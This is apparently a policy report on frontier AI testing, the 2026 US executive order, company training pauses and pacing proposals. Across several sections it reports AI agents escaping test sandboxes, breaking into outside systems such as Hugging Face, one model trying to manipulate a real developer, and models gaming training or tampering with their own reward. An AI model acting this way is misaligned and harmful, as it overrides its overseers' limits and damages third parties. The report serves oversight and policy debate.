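By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. A public chatbot's refusal to help with an attack reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

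One of CAISI's tests is DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the company Scale AI, about chemistry work that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill.

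Developers give access voluntarily, so the time for testing depends on what they will accept. Running an existing test can be quick. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at simulated cyberattacks with seven models in four days. It takes longer to build a new test when models become too capable for the old one, or to work out what a surprising result means.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

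Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. AISI tested the model that month and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The testing began with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could solve the expert-level puzzles, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. Each puzzle tests only one skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine many.

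AISI therefore also used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

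Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who could make 30 such attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

But a real network might not allow 30 attempts. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks to which it already had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

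Other features of the test may have led AISI to underestimate the model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which models an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in May a newer version solved that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

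AISI set no pass mark and did not recommend for or against release. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. A regulator with a veto would have to decide whether 3 successes in 10 were too many. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. Safeguards or good defences could explain the lack of a catastrophe just as well as exaggerated test results could, but it is still a reason not to read a benchmark score as a forecast of harm.

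### From drug-style approval to a voluntary order

Mythos Preview changed the debate in Washington within weeks. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). On 5 May, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

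The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described a possible executive order under which models would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration does not let a company sell a new medicine until the company has shown that the medicine is safe and effective. Under the same rule for AI, a developer would need a licence to release a model and would bear the burden of proof.

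The draft that reached the president was much milder. Developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 90 days before release, though some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. The Washington Times (2026) relays reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed the draft and that OpenAI supported it.

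On 2 June Trump signed a new version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created the following process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether its model counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
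4. The developer and the government may work together to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can fix their own security.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for this language, and Sacks also secured the 30-day limit. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes that the government cannot require a safety test or stop a model's publication. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

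CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* concludes that AI developers, not the government, are shaping policy. But Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thinks Sacks gained little. Cooksey considers the signed order practically the same as the draft apart from the shorter window, and he says the industry still fears that voluntary testing will become compulsory.

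The White House finished the detailed framework in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge how thorough the tests were.

### What part China played

Competition was a reason for testing in the May agreements. NIST said one benefit of the agreements was a clearer understanding within government of "the state of international AI competition". Hassett said the purpose of vetting models was to protect business and government networks.

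Trump used the race argument when he called off the signing on 21 May. He told reporters the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Two days earlier, Vance had said the president wanted to win the AI race "against all other countries in the world".

The signed order does not name China, but it promises to protect American technology from theft by "adversaries" and to enhance "global AI dominance". It attributes America's lead partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to remaining "the global leader in AI innovation".

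In these statements, the president gave the race with China as his reason for rejecting the draft. We can't tell from them how much the race influenced him compared with the lobbying, since companies that want to release products sooner have a commercial reason to make the same argument.

The race argument is weaker against a review at release than against a training licence, because the developer could keep working during the review. It could use the finished model internally and train the next one, so the delay would affect customers much more than research. If the American lead were four months, a 90-day review would therefore not use up three-quarters of it. Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones would also have to wait for the release.

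The delay would still postpone revenue that helps pay for the next model, and American businesses and researchers would get the current one later. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing before release was a "reasonable idea" but could greatly reduce innovation and speed. How harmful the delay is depends mainly on how much of the testing a company can do while preparing for launch.

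### A release that the government did halt

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, reportedly because it could not check users' nationalities in real time (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic about three weeks after imposing them.

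The directive relied on export-control law. It did not contradict the June order, because that order's disclaimer applies only to its section on testing and the order leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged. American developers therefore do not have to seek approval before releasing a model, but may still have to withdraw it afterwards. Companies may find this harder to plan for than a review with a deadline and published criteria. XPR Media's press release *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

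Export controls are also poorly suited to the purpose. They regulate foreigners' access, so the company could still offer a model only to Americans, and the controls would not prevent an American from misusing it.

### What voluntary access is worth

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1.

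AISI could still test Fable 5.1 like any other customer. But the public version blocks certain tasks in cybersecurity and biology, so AISI could not fully test what the model would do without those safeguards.

Anthropic told AISI that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. An explanation emerged later in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph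 story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in the same month, so the case does not prove that AISI has lost its access. But the request shows how easily voluntary testing can be dropped when time is short. If the American test takes 30 days and the British one can only start afterwards, a developer has to wait longer or skip the British test, which no British law requires.

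Losing AISI's test would also mean losing the better-funded tester, since CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The government hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November the centre, which the government had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which could bring the centre more money but could also put pressure on its findings.

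On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA for testing before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

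That deadline limits how far a developer can fall behind its rivals, which answers part of the race argument. It also makes the law depend on adequate staffing, since an overloaded agency would let models through without finishing the review. A compulsory test would still be fairer to careful companies than a voluntary one, because a rival could not launch sooner by refusing to take part.

### The incidents of summer 2026

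Drug approval works at the point of sale because unsold medicine harms no one. But an unreleased AI model can do damage if it can run programs and reach other computers, and several did damage this way in 2026.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. Testing before release would not have covered the internal model most responsible, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The breach of an Australian government health portal in June also reportedly happened during testing.

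Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests on its models since February 2025 and has published details of its own incidents. The Next Web counts four, and in each one Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be isolated from it.

Government testers also had trouble in July, when AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). In one case, Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to some customers, but this happened during the test. Removing a model's safeguards for an evaluation makes the evaluation more dangerous.

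Release tests are still useful despite these incidents. Tests with weak containment led to some of the harm, but without tests nobody would know what the models could do before millions of people had them. The incidents do show that if a government first examines a model shortly before release, it has left an earlier, dangerous stage to the developer.

### Internal use and the limits of a short review

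After testing, developers often use a model internally for weeks or months. Before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

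If a model does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 long tasks, a review of 100 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching it. Staff who give the model 10,000 such tasks will see the behaviour about ten times. A 30-day government review would catch more than a 24-hour one, but it would still cover far fewer tasks than ordinary use. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore wants developers to rely less on a single test and more on gradual deployment, continuous monitoring and permission that they have to renew.

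Release also happens in steps, and they differ in how much a developer can undo.

| Step | Who can use the model | Whether the developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff and the company's own agents | Yes |
| Limited release | Approved partners, as with Mythos 5.1 | Yes |
| General release on the developer's servers | The public | Yes, as with Fable 5 in June |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone with enough computing power | No |

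The 30-day period in the June order ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the developer may start using the model internally before the government sees anything. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can correct a mistake made at release, but it cannot reverse an attack that has already happened.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, even if the release was a mistake. Users can remove the model's safeguards, train it further and connect it to better tools. They can also give it more computing time, which was still improving Mythos Preview's results when AISI's test ended. Evaluators testing a model before publication therefore have to estimate what it could do in other people's hands years later, and even a reassuring result will become less reliable as tools improve.

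A foreign developer can also publish weights without asking the NSA or AISI to test them. But the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so testing a closed American model still gives banks, hospitals and software makers a warning and some time to fix weaknesses before an open model can exploit them.

### Moving the checks earlier

If danger begins before release, regulators can require checks before release. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The agencies recommend that companies limit what agents can reach, bring in outside evaluators to assess the controls, and prepare ways to shut agents down. They also recommend that companies start or resume a training run or an evaluation only if senior leaders accept the risk, according to The Vanguard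 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask companies to report near misses as well, which could help cover incidents that fall outside the legal definitions in California and the EU.

In September, after its models had caused the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI proposed that a developer would need a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear plant operators use them. This is more demanding than an evaluation, which may miss a danger, because the developer has to show why the danger is under control.

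For a cybersecurity test, the safety case would have to explain why the agents could not reach anyone else's computers and what would happen if they did. An outside expert could then try to defeat those barriers before the test began. The expert should come from outside because Anthropic had believed its own tests were closed when the four incidents occurred.

This approach would spare a regulator from having to predict everything a half-trained model might do. Someone would still have to judge how capable an agent the barriers could contain, and that becomes harder as models improve. If a developer changed the model or its tools halfway through training, part of the safety case might no longer apply.

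A check during training also brings back the race argument, because it delays the model's development as well as its launch. The delay would be small if the company wrote the safety case in advance and reused most of it for later runs, but large if a regulator with CAISI's budget had to approve every change. If only one developer or country adopted the requirement, its rivals could keep training. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that disadvantage for a time when they halted some of their own work after the incidents.

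## Restraint by one developer: Anthropic's pause pledge and the halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted work on their own after the incidents, although no law required it and their rivals were free to carry on. Premises 1 and 2 of the race argument hold that a company that slows down loses ground and that its rivals will not slow down too. If so, a company that wants to win should never stop alone. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop alone if necessary. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 for reasons much like the race argument, but still halted some of its work a few months later.

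### The pledge and its removal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic pledged that if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause the training of more powerful models until they were in place, whether or not its rivals also paused.

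Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes a safety roadmap with goals it can revise, and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

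Because of the lead condition, the pledge requires little in a close race. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If neither of two companies has a significant lead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are.

Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic's reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds very powerful AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if someone else does. With three equally placed developers, Anthropic would get there first a third of the time, and the overall chance would be

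1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60% ≈ 67%.

If Anthropic dropped out, the chance would fall to 60%. Stopping would be worthwhile only if it raised the other companies' figure by about 7 percentage points, for instance by persuading them to slow down.

The weakness of this argument is that OpenAI could make the same calculation with the names swapped, and then both would race. The calculation also keeps the 80% and 60% fixed, but an extra competitor may lower both by making everyone hurry. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices. Rivals copy its speed too, and Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still set an example.

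Amodei still makes one unilateral promise. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In 2023, a pause depended on what a model could do and whether the safeguards were ready, which an auditor could examine. A change in the company's beliefs is much harder to check, and thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice in time that it was wrong.

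### If a rival releases first

Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

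On paper, this exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic can decline to pause merely because a rival is close behind. But the clause would let the least careful company lower the others' standards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 60% and still be more protective. The only remaining limit would be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether an adjustment meets it.

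A reasonable defence of the clause is that withholding a model does little to prevent misuse once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This defence is weaker for models that act without authorisation, because a second model that breaks into other people's computers adds to the break-ins committed by the first.

OpenAI does not seem to have needed the clause in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains why the company thought GPT-6 Astra safe enough to release, relies on the model's safeguards and does not mention any rival's release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so the clause may change.

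### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced its first halts on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic described its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table lists these halts and later ones.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
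| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | Other research and work on customer products | Two weeks | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | To get more evidence of alignment and meet stricter security rules |
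| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and external cyber evaluations for unreleased models | Lower-risk training | Several weeks for the training environments, some of which were still paused on 31 August | To add monitoring and stronger isolation after its models' break-ins |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
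| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models | Seven weeks until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January | To protect the weights better and improve alignment |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, though the company did not disclose this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet, and the company fixed those flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a separate review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes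 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

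Anthropic's November delay differs from the other halts because no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic has also begun an experiment in waiting 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

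Anthropic's longest act of restraint was delaying a release. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches. Anthropic could still use the model itself during those months, so the delay hurt its sales more than its research.

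### Repairs the companies needed anyway

Some of these halts would have made sense even for a company with no rivals and no moral concerns. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its training, for instance by addressing notes to a "reviewer" who wasn't mentioned in the task. It discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks a model could cheat on.

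Anthropic later tested what such faults can do by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. A developer that left the faults in place would risk a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

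Premise 1 fails for this kind of pause. Stopping for a month to repair a training process can save more time than it takes, and protecting model weights keeps rivals from stealing them. OpenAI also had a direct interest in finding out how its agents had escaped, since they could damage its own network too.

This explanation accounts less well for OpenAI's decision to hold its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, because the two-week pause had already given it time to secure its systems. Anthropic's waiting period also has no obvious commercial benefit, although the company may lose little by waiting only two weeks.

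### Pressure from outside

Both companies also had reason to fear what governments would do. OpenAI told the administration that it planned to delay Astra before the public knew of the plan, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, carried an article that covered both OpenAI's tighter controls and calls in Congress for action on AI risks.

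California's subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI came too late to cause the summer halts, but the company could have expected similar legal action once its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Another break-in just before a share sale could cost a company far more than losing two weeks of training.

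If fear of a lawsuit or a new law made the companies stop, government pressure can produce restraint even before a legislature passes a common rule. But the effect may fade when politicians lose interest, and it depends on the public finding out about incidents. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

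### What the halts cost

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, told TIME in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that experts estimated the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had used $4–15 million of computing. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or about $74 million a day, so even the higher figure is about five hours' revenue. The estimate excludes the cost of the delay itself, which nobody outside the company can calculate.

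OpenAI may lose more work to the new monitoring than it lost to the pause. It estimates that monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is used to run models rather than update them. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could therefore do only 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, as much of the monitored work. Losing a sixth of that work for a year is equivalent to stopping it for two months. Other parts of training don't have the same overhead, so OpenAI's models won't necessarily arrive two months later.

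Restraint also takes staff time. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. In November it began moving over 100 more employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Most of this restraint left current sales alone, and a company can delay next year's model more easily while this year's is selling well. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it had updated both Fable and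 Mythos on 9 November.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% but points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, so the news was already a month old.

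The prospectus is better evidence than the share price. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic listed the delay among its risk factors and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had reason to be accurate. The warning supports premise 1, at least as Anthropic sees it, but the company still delayed its training.

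### Whether they were spending a lead

The companies may also have been far enough ahead to give up some of their lead for safety, like the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. This fits what Amodei wrote about Mythos.

It fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI announced a pause first, even though it was behind on revenue. In the second quarter, it had revenue of $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and some of its investors were disappointed that it was not catching up. OpenAI may still have thought it was ahead technically, because it had Astra, a model it considered far better at hacking than its predecessor. Outsiders could not compare Astra with whatever Anthropic was using internally, so they cannot tell which company was ahead.

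Outsiders also cannot be sure how much either company slowed. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. 刘 found the same suspicion about OpenAI among Chinese internet users, some of whom thought laboratories might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly.

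Another commenter replies that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose a fake pause. California's whistleblower protections might not cover that person, because continuing development during a voluntary pause may be neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach of the law. An evaluator with access to compute records could determine much more easily whether the pause was real.

### What rivals did meanwhile

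Premise 2 was partly wrong in August, when both leading companies had some training on hold. Neither appears to have slowed because the other had. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic had probably already paused some of its training environments by then, but it did not say so until the end of the month, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, that pause was smaller than OpenAI's.

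OpenAI's openness did make Anthropic more careful in another way. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to search for similar incidents. It checked 141,000 evaluation runs, found three break-ins, and then paused its external tests. Telling a rival about a danger can evidently lead it to take precautions even if neither company has promised the other anything.

Neither company held back its releases when the other paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was delaying its pretraining. Developers plan releases well in advance, so these dates do not show that either company sped up to exploit the other's pause. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours of Amodei announcing the delay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according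 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would not necessarily delay the models either company was then training.

### From weeks to years

The halts refute the simplest version of the race argument, that no competitor ever stops alone. They provide much less evidence about longer restraint, because a developer's losses may not grow steadily as it waits. Suppose a developer is 13 weeks ahead of a rival that keeps its speed. After two six-week delays, it has lost some sales but is still 1 week ahead. A third delay puts it 5 weeks behind, and customers who want the best model have a reason to leave.

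A company that paused for longer would also have to solve harder problems. The summer and September halts mostly gave engineers time to isolate computers, add monitoring and repair faulty training environments, which they could do in weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under stricter rules, but it had another incident about three weeks later, when a research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. Nobody can say how long it would take to make a much more capable model reliably safe, so a company that promised to wait for that could not tell its investors how much the promise would cost.

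The public record is also selective, because it includes halts that companies made and disclosed but few that they considered and rejected. According to Exame, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that the companies were debating whether to keep some future models internal or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt.

The delay could test Anthropic's restraint more severely in January if its security and alignment work is still unfinished. Anthropic would then have to either start anyway or wait longer while OpenAI sells a newer model.

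## Agreement among developers: the White House Accord and proposals to slow down together

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a common limit, neither would have to wait while the other sold a newer model. Many of their employees, and then their chief executives, called for such coordination in the summer and autumn of 2026. By early December the developers had signed one joint agreement with the government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it covers safety controls and does not limit the speed of development.

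### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later reached 1,324. The programmer Simon Willison noted that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

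The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing placed no burden on their employers.

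The signatories accept premise 2 of the race argument, that rivals will not slow down too, but they conclude that governments should create a way to slow everyone at once. An Axios headline calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). If the companies are instead in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do, a pact might need reliable checks but not enforcement.

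### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators, such as METR, work inside each frontier developer with access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety procedures and report incidents as they happen.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer continued. Limits could also apply to training compute, to the structure of training runs or to the use of AI to improve AI.
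3. Governments extend the coordination worldwide, including to authoritarian states, with inspections to check compliance.

A company can take the first step alone. Anthropic committed to it in the essay, and OpenAI promised to do the same. After Amodei's second essay, thezvi wrote that the developers were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, because they also wanted to protect their intellectual property.

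Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That would be $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. An evaluator paid that much might hesitate to publish a finding its client disliked.

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. According to a hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. States could set stricter rules, and a company that followed the law could still be liable for harm.

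A speed limit is hard to check from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that the arms treaties Amodei takes as his model limited missiles, which satellites could count, while a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An evaluator inside the company could tell the two apart, so the objection applies less to American developers that have admitted evaluators than to developers that have not.

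### Supporters and opponents

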